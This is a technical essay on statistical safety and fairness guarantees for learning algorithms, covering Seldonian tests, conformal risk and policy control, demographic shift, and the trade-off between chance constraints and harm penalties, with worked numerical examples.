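With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a bound of α on the average risk still allows a 10% chance of a risk of 0.5 or more. For example, a method with a risk of 0.5 in one run out of ten and no risk in the others has an average risk of exactly 0.05.

Both conversions require more data than testing for the desired promise directly. Suppose a company wants a risk of at most 5% with probability 90%. A direct test takes 45 winters without a shortage. To get the same promise from a limit on the average risk, the company would have to set that limit at 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which takes 199 winters without a shortage. In the other direction, a risk of at most 4% with probability 99% implies an average of at most 5%, but it takes 113 winters without a shortage, compared with 19 for testing the average directly. The conversions are therefore most useful for comparing guarantees that developers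 have already given. A user who can still choose the method should pick one that provides the desired promise directly.

### An average over time

To keep a robot or car out of dangerous states, engineers can in principle compute a *safety value* for every state. From any state with a positive value, a matching safe policy is guaranteed to avoid danger forever, even in the worst case. But this computation is impractical for systems with many variables, so developers train a neural network to approximate the values, and the guarantee no longer holds.

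Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, replace it with a promise about the long run. Their filter lets the ordinary policy act while its predicted safety value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise switches to the learned safe policy. After each step it checks whether the prediction was too optimistic by more than its current margin, and updates a working error rate:

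αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after such an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. A lower αₜ gives a wider margin. With α = λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.0475 and each step without one raises it by 0.0025, so it takes 19 error-free steps to offset one error.

After T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ).

If the working rate also starts at 0.05, this is 20/T. The share of errors is then at most 25% after 100 steps, 7% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. The bound does not require exchangeable data, which matters because each state of a moving car depends on the one before.

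In two simulated driving tasks, the filter led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft rather than hard. It covers errors in a learned estimate of safety, not collisions, and they do not certify the learned safe policy. A guarantee about an average over time is also better suited to harms that allow recovery, such as a heating company's shortage one winter, than to harms that may not, such as a car crash.

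### Capping the departure from a trusted policy

*Conformal Policy Control* applies the average-risk promise to policies. The user has a safe policy π₀, with a risk known to be at most α, and a new policy π that someone has optimised for performance. The method mixes the two by capping how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe one. For each action a, it computes

min(π(a), β π₀(a))

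and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy.

In an invented example, the safe policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 4. Only action C causes harm, and it does so half the time.

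| Cap β | Probabilities of A, B and C | Risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (safe policy) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 7 (new policy) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.35 | 3.30 |

With a limit of α = 0.2, a test of the whole new policy would reject it and leave the user with a reward of 1.60. A cap of β = 2 would keep 59% of the improvement. The cap applies before rescaling, so the mixed policy can take an action more than β times as often as the safe policy does. At β = 2, it takes action C four times as often.

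The user has to estimate the unknown risks from the safe policy's records. The method weights the records by importance sampling and adds an imaginary new case with the largest weight and the greatest possible harm. It raises β from a low value as long as this weighted average stays within α. Suppose there are 100 records, ten of them of action C, and five of those ten are harmful. At β = 2 the estimate is (5 × 4 + 4)/(100 + 4), or 23%, which exceeds α, so the method has to stop at about β = 1.58, where the average reward is 2.47. With 1,000 records in the same proportions, β could rise to about 1.95 and the reward to 2.59.

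#### The guarantee and the experiments

Raising β does not always raise the risk, so the proof for ordinary conformal risk control does not carry over. The new guarantee is

average harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where s is the average relative change in the chosen β when one case replaces another in the calibration data. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the bound is 0.24, so a user who needs 0.2 has to allow for the difference. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These take too long to compute when the records come from several earlier policies, and the working version approximates them.

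The experiments cover four tasks:

- **Medical answers.** A filter removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, using a related method that adjusts the filter's threshold instead of a policy. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more. Learn then Test is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it makes the stronger, high-probability promise.
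- **Choosing training data.** On three data sets, the method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the limit of 20% while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the limit.
- **Searching for the maximum of a function.** With a limit of 40%, the rate of forbidden choices stayed well below it. A standard method exceeded 40% at all three settings tried, and its rewards were no better or slightly worse.
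- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, the share of unusable proposals soon rose above 80%. Limits above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.

The last result shows that a limit does not always reduce performance. But a design process that may fail more than 60% of the time is far from safe in the usual sense. An unusable sequence wastes a trial but hurts nobody, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a strict limit on serious harm would reduce performance.

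### Treating people without harming too many

A treatment can help on average and still harm some of the people who receive it. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) limit the probability that a new person both receives the treatment and does worse because of it. This probability must be at most α on average over data sets and new people. The trusted policy here is to treat nobody, and the new policy may treat any number of people within that limit.

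Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person is either treated or not. The method therefore counts everyone who might be an example of harm, meaning treated people with bad outcomes and untreated people with good ones. For each kind of person, it uses whichever of these two groups gives the tighter limit on harm. If only 10% of similar people do well without treatment, the treatment can harm at most 10% of them, however many treated people do badly.

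A model ranks people by how promising the treatment looks for them. The method then calculates, for each new person,

(1 + number of possible harms among people ranked at least as high) / (1 + number of people in the calibration data),

and treats the person if the result is at most α. With 399 people in the calibration data and α = 0.025, it treats anyone with no more than nine possible harms at or above their rank. If the data come from a randomised experiment, the promise holds even when the ranking is poor, but a poor ranking means that fewer people benefit.

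In simulations with 500 to 2,000 people and a limit of 10%, the method stayed within the limit and three alternatives far exceeded it. The simulations used the most harmful populations consistent with the observable data. One of the alternatives assumes that such populations do not occur, so the comparison shows how far it can exceed the limit when that assumption is wrong, more than how often that happens.

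Jin and Egami also applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards. Harm meant that someone would have scored below 50 after a neutral conversation but did not after the persuasive one. With a limit of 2.5%, the results for 667 people were:

| Who gets the persuasive conversation | People treated | Estimated upper limit on harm | Good outcomes |
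|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| The method, aiming for the best outcomes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| The method, aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

When the method aimed for the best outcomes, it kept about 89% of the improvement from treating everyone. However, the evidence that treating everyone would break the 2.5% limit is weaker than it looks, because the 3.9% figure is an upper bound on harm. Its standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so even this bound is not clearly above 2.5%.

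The limit is a share of the whole population, not of the people treated. Here the difference is small, because the method treated 91% of people, and 2.5% of everyone is about 2.7% of those treated. If it had treated only 5% of people, half of them could have been harmed without breaking the promise.

### Guarantees for a model someone else trained

Many users cannot retrain the model they depend on. Conformal risk control and Learn then Test suit them because both require only the model's outputs, labelled cases not used to train it, and a setting to adjust, such as the score at which a classifier raises an alarm. Jin and Egami's method can also use a ranking from an outside model.

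The method in *Conformal Policy Control* can make an unsafe outside model safe enough to use, whereas a safety test could only reject it. The method draws actions from the new policy and discards some of them. In the invented example with β = 2, it would keep every A and B but only 29% of the Cs. It would discard half of all draws, so each action would take about twice as much computation. The method also requires the exact probability of each action under both policies, which is unavailable for many commercial language models.

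A Seldonian learner could get a similar benefit by using a mixed policy as its candidate. The limit would then hold with probability 1 − δ instead of on average, but the learner would need more data and might still return no solution.

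## When the assumptions behind a guarantee fail

The guarantees described so far hold only if the records are independent draws from the population in which people will use the solution, and g captures the harm the user cares about. A t-test also needs a sample average that is close to normally distributed. If one of these conditions fails, the chance of a harmful solution can be far above δ, and the software's output will not show it.

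### A different population

Suppose, in an invented example, that a grade-predicting line treats women and men from private schools alike but predicts 0.10 grade points too much for women from public schools. If 30% of women and 30% of men come from public schools, the overall gap is 0.03, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. At a university where the share is 70%, the same line has a gap of 0.07. More records from the first university would only make the learner surer of the 0.03. (A change in the share of women would do no damage here, because d compares the average for women with the average for men, however many there are of each.)

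*Demographic shift* occurs when the shares of some groups change but the people within each group stay the same. Shifty, a family of Seldonian learners from 2022, extends the fairness guarantee to this case. If the user knows the new shares, the learner can weight the old records to match, as in importance sampling. Each public-school record gets a weight of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each private-school record gets 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 57% of the number of records, so the learner needs more data for the same margin. If the user knows only a range, such as 30% to 70%, the line has to pass at the worst share in that range. Shifty needs no records from the new population, but it does need the new shares or a range that contains them.

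Two teams repeated the original experiments with broadly similar results. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, confirmed that the fairness guarantee was reliable but could not confirm that it held without losing accuracy. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, added a new data set and a different type of classifier. In their code repository, *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, they write that Shifty never returned an unfair model and lost only about 3% in accuracy compared with other fair learners. But they did not find enough evidence that more data stops Shifty from refusing to return a model, so refusals may partly explain why it never returned an unfair one.

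Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) ran a harder test, using real differences between places, in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. They trained classifiers on 80,000 people from California to predict income and tested them in 11 other states. Every constrained method had to keep the shares of White and other residents predicted to have a high income within 0.01 of each other. Their method, STABLE, blends classifiers trained for different racial compositions. It also tries to hold the overall share of positive predictions near a target, because that share can change even when the gap between groups stays fixed. If a classifier predicts a high income for 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the overall share can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the population's make-up.

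| Method | Accuracy | Average gap in the new states | Largest departure from the target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Constraint during training | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Correction after training | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.006 | 0.403 |

Only Shifty kept the average gap within 0.01. The other constrained methods had gaps four to eight times the limit. A different racial composition could not have caused this by itself, because the gap compares the groups' rates, not their sizes. Sampling error is unlikely to explain most of it, given the size of the training sample. The people within each group probably also differed from Californians, and Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the real shift does not exactly match the one in their theory.

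Shifty's success is less useful than it looks. Its accuracy fell by ten percentage points, and its share of positive predictions was 40 points from the target in the worst state. These figures suggest that it gives nearly everyone the same prediction, which would satisfy this limit anywhere. On COMPAS, a standard data set about reoffending, its accuracy stayed close to 50%. Taturyan and colleagues also discarded the runs in which Shifty refused, which were up to half of the runs at some tolerances on the two smaller data sets. STABLE was slightly more accurate than the unconstrained classifier, so a fairness limit does not always reduce accuracy after a shift.

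Populations also change over time. *Fairness Transferability* (2022) shows that a classifier trained on US data from 2014 may become both less fair and less accurate in some states by 2018. The surest remedy is to rerun the safety test on cases from the new population. If the differences in prediction error have a standard deviation of one grade point, a line with no measured gap needs about 1,540 new pairs to pass at a tolerance of 0.05. The university needs to train a new line only if the old one fails.

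### A harm that nobody specified

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address "undesirable behavior that the user never considered". A learner can meet its limit on g with certainty and still cause harm of this kind. It may even cause more of this harm than an unconstrained learner would, because it gives up other things to meet the limit.

In the example of the invented job applicants, closing the gap between the groups raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 1.00, by the same amount in each group. The share of applicants for whom the line's prediction of their aptitude is off by more than one point rises from 22% to 32% in both groups. If the user's main concern is that individuals get badly wrong scores, the constraint has made both groups worse off, including the one whose aptitude least squares underestimated.

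Bias in the records can also carry over into g. The discrimination statistic compares predictions with recorded grades. If lecturers mark women 0.2 points too low for the same work, a line with d = 0 predicts the unfair marks correctly and passes. A larger test set cannot reveal the problem because its grades would have the same bias, and it cannot correct a learned cost model for a language model for the same reason.

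The obvious repair is to write another function g for each foreseeable harm and to monitor outcomes after release for harms that nobody foresaw. Limiting how far a new policy departs from a trusted one also gives some protection against unforeseen harms. In the invented example for *Conformal Policy Control*, a cap of β = 2 led to a policy that took no action more than four times as often as the safe policy did. If the action alone determines how likely a harm is, any harm can then occur at most four times as often as under the safe policy. This limit is loose, but it applies even to harms that nobody has defined.

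### Records that depend on one another

A classifier that misses none of 2,995 malignant tumours meets a limit of 0.1% on its miss rate at δ = 0.05. Suppose, though, that the tumours came from 100 hospitals, about 30 from each, and that the classifier misses either every tumour or none at a given hospital, depending on the scanner. The record then amounts to only 100 independent cases and supports a limit of about 3%.

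Milder dependence also matters. If groups of m cases have a correlation of ρ (rho) within each group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 30 cases per hospital and a correlation of only 0.05 between cases in the same hospital, the variance of the mean is 2.45 times what it would be if the cases were independent, so the correct margin is 57% wider. A t-test that ignores the grouping and has a stated failure probability δ of 2.5% passes a solution right at the limit about 10.5% of the time. If δ is one in a million, the actual rate is about 0.12%, more than 1,000 times as high. The same mistake about the variance multiplies the failure probability by a larger factor when δ is smaller.

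The user can fix this by treating each hospital's average as one case. The test then needs enough hospitals, and more tumours from the same hospitals add little. Deliberate corruption of the data is a separate danger. Earlier work cited by Taturyan and colleagues shows that malicious noise in training records can seriously undermine fairness constraints.

#### Data shaped by the system's own decisions

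The use of a system often determines which outcomes its owner can see. Suppose an employer uses the line with no gap between groups A and B, and hires everyone with a predicted aptitude above zero. It later measures the aptitude of only the people it hired. Among them, the line overestimates group A by 0.29 points on average and group B by 0.92, because applicants from group B needed more luck in their scores to get over the threshold. The line now seems to have a gap of 0.63, even though it has none among all applicants.

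If the employer retrains on these records with a tolerance of 0.1, the safety test will probably reject the fair line. If a line through zero has an acceptable gap among the people hired, its gap among all applicants is at least 1.4 points in favour of group A. Using the safety test on biased records can therefore do more damage than using no test.

The employer could avoid this by hiring one in 20 of the applicants below the threshold at random and giving each of their records a weight of 20. The weighted records would then represent all applicants. However, the employer would make some weak hires, and the large weights would make the estimates noisier. The insulin study needed random variation in doses for a similar reason.

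When the feedback comes only from a change of policy, the developer knows how often each policy takes each action and can reweight the old records, as in *Conformal Policy Control*. Reweighting assumes that the environment stays the same, but people may react to the new policy. In an example from *Fairness Transferability*, loan applicants might change their details or stop applying in response to a lending policy trained on past data. The lender cannot learn from old records how applicants will respond, so it needs new records collected under the new policy, perhaps from a small trial.

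### Rare, large losses

How much the t-test's normal approximation matters depends on how the harm is distributed. Suppose a treatment policy lowers a harm score by 1 point in 999 of every 1,000 cases and raises it by 1,000 points in the remaining case. The policy raises the score by an average of 0.001 points per case, which slightly exceeds a limit of zero on the average change.

If the large loss never occurs in the test, the measured spread is zero and the policy passes at any δ. These are the real chances that it passes:

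| Cases tested | Stated δ = 0.05 | Stated δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 0.28% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 0.003% |

With 10,000 cases, the t-test's actual failure rate is close to δ when δ = 0.05, but almost 3,000 times δ when δ is one in a million. Even with 100,000 cases, it is still about 30 times the smaller δ. A sample large enough for the normal approximation at an ordinary δ may therefore be too small for a very small one.

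An empirical Bernstein bound remains valid at every sample size in the table. A policy with no large losses would pass after about 8,600 cases at δ = 0.05, or about 33,900 at δ = 10⁻⁶. But the user must know the largest possible loss to use the bound. If the user assumes it is 1,000 when it is actually 10,000, this guarantee also rests on a false assumption.

### Adding the chance that the assumptions are wrong

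Let r be the probability that at least one assumption fails. When that happens, the guarantee sets no limit, and the solution could be unsafe with a probability of up to 1. Otherwise the probability is at most δ. The total is therefore at most

r + (1 − r)δ.

With r = 1%, a user gets the following totals. The last column repeats the number of test pairs needed for a line with no gap to pass the t-test nine times in ten in the job-applicant example:

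| Stated δ | Worst-case total | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.95% | 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 1.99% | 3,560 |
| 0.001 | 1.10% | 4,870 |
| One in a million | 1.0001% | 8,550 |

Going from 0.05 to 0.001 nearly doubles the data required and cuts the total by more than four-fifths. Going further, to one in a million, takes another 3,680 pairs and lowers the total by only a tenth of a percentage point.

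*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same argument about calculations of catastrophic risk. An expert's calculated probability of disaster is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. The theory, model or arithmetic may be wrong, and if the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated risk, the estimate is suspect. The paper's test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody could be that sure of having made no mistake. This doesn't mean the collider was dangerous, since a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

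For the same reason, r + (1 − r)δ is often too pessimistic. Suppose the only doubtful assumption is that the hospitals' records are independent, and that their correlation is at most 0.05. If the assumption fails, a stated δ of one in a million becomes 0.12% in the worst case. With r = 1%, the total is then 0.01 × 0.0012 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 13 in a million. That is 13 times the stated δ but far below the roughly 1% that r + (1 − r)δ gives. Users can often get a much lower limit if they can say how an assumption might fail.

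#### Whether a conditional guarantee is still worth having

Defenders of these guarantees can reply that a conditional guarantee still removes one source of failure, an unlucky sample, and states its assumptions where others can check them. The point about luck is sound for moderate values of δ. In the job applicant example, least squares exceeds the tolerance almost every time when it has plenty of data. A tested learner with δ = 0.05 and a 1% chance of false assumptions exceeds it at most 5.95% of the time. A test is therefore still useful when the assumptions are uncertain, although that uncertainty is a good reason not to demand a δ as small as one in a million.

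Because the original guarantee openly assumed that the population would stay the same, the designers of Shifty could see what to relax, and two other teams could test the result. Checking assumptions can also be a better use of effort than lowering δ. If δ is 0.001 and a check catches nine out of ten failed assumptions before release, r falls from 1% to about 0.1% and the total from 1.10% to 0.20%. More data from the same source could lower δ but not r, so without the check the total would stay above 1%.

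The assumptions differ in how easy they are to check. A user can compare the make-up of two populations without knowing any outcomes, and can look for correlation within hospitals in the existing records. To check whether people within each group behave as they did before, the user needs outcomes from the new population, and with enough of those it is simpler to repeat the safety test. The user has to work out the largest possible loss from knowledge of the problem, because a loss that has never happened does not appear in the data. The hardest assumption to check is that g covers everything important, because no test of g will reveal a harm that nobody thought to include in it.

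## Whether harm should be a limit or a cost

Under a safety constraint, harm up to the limit carries no penalty, and no gain in performance can make up for harm beyond it. The alternative is to penalise every unit of harm equally. The learner then maximises performance minus λ (lambda) times harm, where λ is a penalty weight that converts harm into units of performance.

### The case for one objective

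*Expected utility theory* starts from a few axioms about consistent choice. A person who obeys them chooses as if she gave every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) points out that a fixed limit on the probability of ruin contradicts two of these axioms.

One objection to a limit is that it violates continuity, because no gain can make up for even a tiny increase in risk above it. An investor with a 5% limit on the chance of ruin has to reject a portfolio with a 5.01% chance, however much it earns.

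The other is independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse a preference between them. Suppose plan A scores 10 and fails 8% of the time, while plans B and C both score 5 and never fail. The limit rules out A, so the user picks B. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the user's plan or C is carried out. Choosing A gives an average score of 7.5 and a 4% chance of failure, which is within the limit, so the user switches to A, even though the coin flip provides no information about A or B.

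If an investor cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accepts the axioms, she has to maximise

expected wealth − c × Pr(ruin),

where c is a fixed charge for ruin. The formula allows any risk at a high enough reward, and it always gives credit for lowering the risk.

A limit gives no credit for making a design safer than required. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, compare a product design that just meets its reliability limit with one that costs a penny more and never fails. An engineer who minimises cost within the limit will always choose the cheaper design, perhaps without noticing the safer one. If the limit allows 5% of products to fail, adding a charge of more than 20 cents per failure would reverse that choice.

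Using the same limit everywhere can also make total error higher than necessary. Suppose an employer recruits from the invented population of job applicants and from a second population whose résumé scores have twice the noise variance. Allowing a gap of 0.1 in each gives mean squared errors of 0.91 and 1.81. Allowing no gap in the first and 0.2 in the second gives errors of 1.00 and 1.64. The gaps still add up to 0.2, but the total error falls from 2.72 to 2.64. A learner that applied the same penalty per unit of gap in both populations would achieve this reduction.

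### The case for a limit

Applicants in the second population could reasonably object to that saving, because their gap has doubled and greater equality among other applicants does not help them. Unlike setting a separate limit for each population, adding up the gaps assumes that one group's gain can offset another's loss.

The penalty weight, λ, is also hard to choose. An employer can say that a gap of 0.1 points is acceptable, but producing that gap would take a λ of 0.85 in the first population and 1.8 in the second. Thomas and colleagues argue that users need extensive knowledge of the problem, or further data analysis, to balance a penalty properly. A defender of the single objective can reply that λ should express how much the gap matters, not produce a gap chosen beforehand. But then the user has to say how many units of squared error a point of unfairness is worth, which few people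 can do.

Some moral philosophers deny that enough small benefits can outweigh a serious harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that the rescuers should do it anyway, however many people are watching. If they simply added up welfare, and each viewer's annoyance counted for something, they would have to leave him there once the audience was large enough.

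This example is less decisive for small risks. Broadcasting any match exposes technicians to some chance of an accident, yet hardly anyone thinks broadcasts should stop. People seem much more willing to accept a small chance of harm in exchange for benefits than the certain suffering of someone they can identify. A limit on probability partly fits that attitude, but the user still has to decide how much risk is too much, and that decision will inevitably depend in part on the size of the benefits.

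The third argument for a limit is that a penalty multiplies an estimate of harm, which can be badly wrong. In the insulin study, the unconstrained learner penalised low blood sugar but still often increased it when data were scarce. Suppose a treatment gains 1 point per use but has a side effect that loses 1,000 points, so it is worth using only if the side effect occurs in fewer than 0.1% of uses. If no harm occurs in 500 trial uses, a learner that maximises the measured average will adopt the treatment.

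A careful user of expected utility would combine the measured rate of zero with her prior beliefs rather than treat it as the truth. If she began by thinking every harm rate equally likely, she now expects a rate of 1/502, or 0.2%, and rejects the treatment. If her prior beliefs were equivalent to having seen one harm in 1,000 earlier uses, she now expects 1/1,500, or 0.07%, and adopts it. The argument therefore counts against learners that rely on raw estimates, not against expected utility itself. But with so little data, the decision depends on her prior. A safety test that requires a clean record needs no prior, and with δ = 0.05 the treatment would still fail it after 500 harmless uses.

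### When information makes things worse

R. A. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) described a problem with probability limits, which is that free information can have a negative value under them. In a simplified version, a heating company chooses between a cheap plan that costs 1 and meets demand in 95% of winters, and a full plan that costs 10 and always meets demand. The company's probability of running short may be at most 5%, so it uses the cheap plan every year.

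Suppose the company now gets a perfect forecast of which winters will be hard. If it applies its limit after hearing the forecast, it must use the full plan in a hard winter, because the cheap plan is certain to fail. Its expected cost rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, so the forecast leaves the company 0.45 worse off by its own objective.

A partial forecast can do less damage than a perfect one, which was part of Blau's puzzle. If it identifies only half of the hard winters and never raises a false alarm, the expected cost is 1.225. But if it identifies 80% of hard winters and raises false alarms in 10% of the others, the expected cost rises to about 2.2, because the company has to use the full plan after every warning.

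Free information normally cannot hurt, because anyone who gets it can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) argues that for people who judge each option by the worst of the probabilities they consider possible, free information can have a negative value only when they have no option that ignores it. The company is in a similar position, because its limit forbids the cheap plan once it knows the winter will be hard.

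#### The reply and what it gives up

In their 1975 reply, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper argued that the limit applies to the whole *decision rule*, which states in advance what the company will do after each possible forecast. The 1972 survey by Charnes and colleagues had already distinguished a limit on the total probability of failure from a limit on the probability given what the company has learned. The rule "use the cheap plan whatever the forecast" fails in 5% of winters, which is acceptable under the first kind of limit. The cost therefore stays at 1, and the value of the forecast is zero rather than negative.

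The reply restores consistency but no longer guarantees customers protection in a given winter. The company may know that this winter will be hard, choose the cheap plan anyway, and leave its customers without oil while staying within its limit. If one winter in ten were hard, the cheapest acceptable rule would use the full plan in half of the winters the company knows to be hard and let its customers run short in the other half.

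A Seldonian learner's δ has the same drawback. If a user later finds a reason to distrust her data set, she cannot rely on δ, because the guarantee allows the learner to fail on such data sets.

With a price on shortages, the puzzle disappears. Let each shortage cost L. Without the forecast, the cheap plan costs 1 + 0.05L on average. With it, the company uses the full plan in a hard winter only if L is above 9, because only then does avoiding the shortage justify the extra cost. At L = 9 or below, the company ignores the forecast and loses nothing. Above 9, the forecast has a positive value. For L = 100, the comparison is:

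| Treatment of shortages | Expected cost without forecast | Expected cost with forecast | Value of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit applied after the forecast | 1.00 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| Limit on the whole decision rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Price of 100 per shortage | 6.00 | 1.45 | 4.55 |

The first and third rows lead to the same actions. The forecast seems harmful in the first row only because the company counts what it pays for the full plan but not the shortages it avoids.

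All three treatments also choose the cheap plan when there is no forecast, but agreement on one decision does not make a limit and a price equivalent. A dispute in *Management Science* concerned this point. R. Jagannathan had introduced a utility function under which information behaves normally. In 1987, I. H. LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* that using this function created a different problem and so did not refute Blau. Jagannathan replied in *Response* that LaValle's claim depended on a misstated result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information in terms of a probability limit. The table supports LaValle's general point, whether or not his proof is sound.

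In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, A. J. Hogan, J. G. Morris and H. E. Thompson (1981) called chance constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with the necessary care. *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* counters that their analysis of a simple, artificial example was wrong.

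### Spending the failure allowance

A limit on probability can also reward deliberate failure. Take the job applicants again, and let the designer know the population exactly, so that the learner could return a safe line every time. It could still return the least squares line, which breaks the limit of 0.1, in a random 5% of runs and the most accurate safe line in the rest. Its expected error would be

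0.95 × 0.908 + 0.05 × 0.667 = 0.895,

which is about 0.012 lower than if it were always safe. It satisfies the constraint with δ = 0.05, so by the formal definition it is the better learner. In fact, no other learner of this kind does better.

Forbidding random choices would not prevent this. The learner could look at the last two digits of the first applicant's score and return the unsafe line when they fall between 00 and 04. The published Seldonian algorithms do not behave this way because their designers put every candidate through a safety test, but the constraint does not require that test.

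The gain is larger in other problems. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) gives a path-planning example with a 1% limit on the chance of failure. Tossing a coin to choose between a safe path and an unsafe one meets the limit at an average cost of 15, compared with 20 without the coin toss. With K constraints, a random choice among K + 1 plans can achieve the lowest possible cost.

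Arzac's objection to fixed limits has the same source. In his example, three portfolios have these properties:

| Portfolio | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35% | 0.89 |
| Middle | 55% | 0.97 |
| Bold | 75% | 1.12 |

An investor who limits the chance of ruin to 55% would choose the middle portfolio. Choosing between the other two by coin toss gives the same 55% chance of ruin and an expected wealth of 1.005, so no penalty for ruin could make the middle portfolio the best of the three. Arzac also proves that this flaw disappears when returns are normally distributed and their mean is above the survival level.

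In problems with a sequence of decisions, the limit can distort behaviour even when the policy makes no random choices. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) considers a limit on the probability that a system ever becomes unsafe during its run. The best policy depends on whether a violation has already happened. After the first violation, the run counts as a failure whatever follows, so avoiding further violations no longer helps meet the limit. For example, a delivery robot that has bumped into one pedestrian could save time by no longer avoiding others. When every safe action performs poorly on the objective, the best policy may even favour actions that are likely to cause a violation.

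In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual practice of averaging costs over safe and unsafe runs, because it rewards a policy for having low costs when it fails. For example, one plan might always cost 10, while another costs 10.5 when it works and 0.5 when it fails. If both fail 5% of the time, both have an average cost of 10, but the second is worse for a user who needs a working system because it costs more when it works.

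Bordley and Pollock avoid this by giving every failure the same value, no better than that of the worst successful outcome, so a failed run gets no credit for being cheap or accurate. They also replace the utility function, which engineers find hard to state, with the probability that the design meets all its constraints and costs less than an uncertain budget. If the heating company's budget follows an exponential distribution, the full plan has the higher probability when the average budget is above about 175, and the cheap plan does when it is below that.

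These examples show that a limit on the probability of failure sets how much failure the user will accept, but doesn't express a wish to avoid harm within that limit. A learner that maximises performance therefore has an incentive to fail as often as the limit allows whenever that improves performance.

### Combining limits and costs

A designer can combine a limit with a penalty for harm, so that the learner maximises performance minus the penalty and must still keep its failure probability below δ. In the regression example, deliberate failure reduces the error by 0.241 in each run where it occurs, so a fixed penalty above 0.241 for every unsafe line removes the incentive to fail. A penalty proportional to the gap does so only if λ is at least 0.85. If the population were known, either penalty, set this high, would be enough to keep the learner within the limit. The limit is still useful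 because the learner has to estimate harm from data and the user may have set the penalty too low.

This combination also handles the case where one design is safer for a penny more, and it makes the heating company's forecast valuable whenever a shortage costs more than 9. It only partly answers Scanlon's objection, because small gains can still outweigh harm up to the limit.

A fixed penalty also has a weakness, because it ignores how severe a failure is. Arzac notes that an investor who is already below the survival level and faces only a fixed penalty for ruin will seek out risk. Like the delivery robot, she has nothing more to lose. A penalty that grows with the harm preserves a reason for caution after the first failure.

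Limits on severity address the same weakness directly. Suppose the user also requires that the gap exceed 0.3 in at most 0.1% of runs. Deliberate failure is still worthwhile, but its benefit falls from 0.012 to about 0.007. A limit of 0.1 on the average gap in the worst 5% of runs (a form of conditional value at risk) removes the benefit entirely, because the deliberate failures are those worst runs. Neither limit helps with the safer design, because neither counts improvements beyond what it requires.

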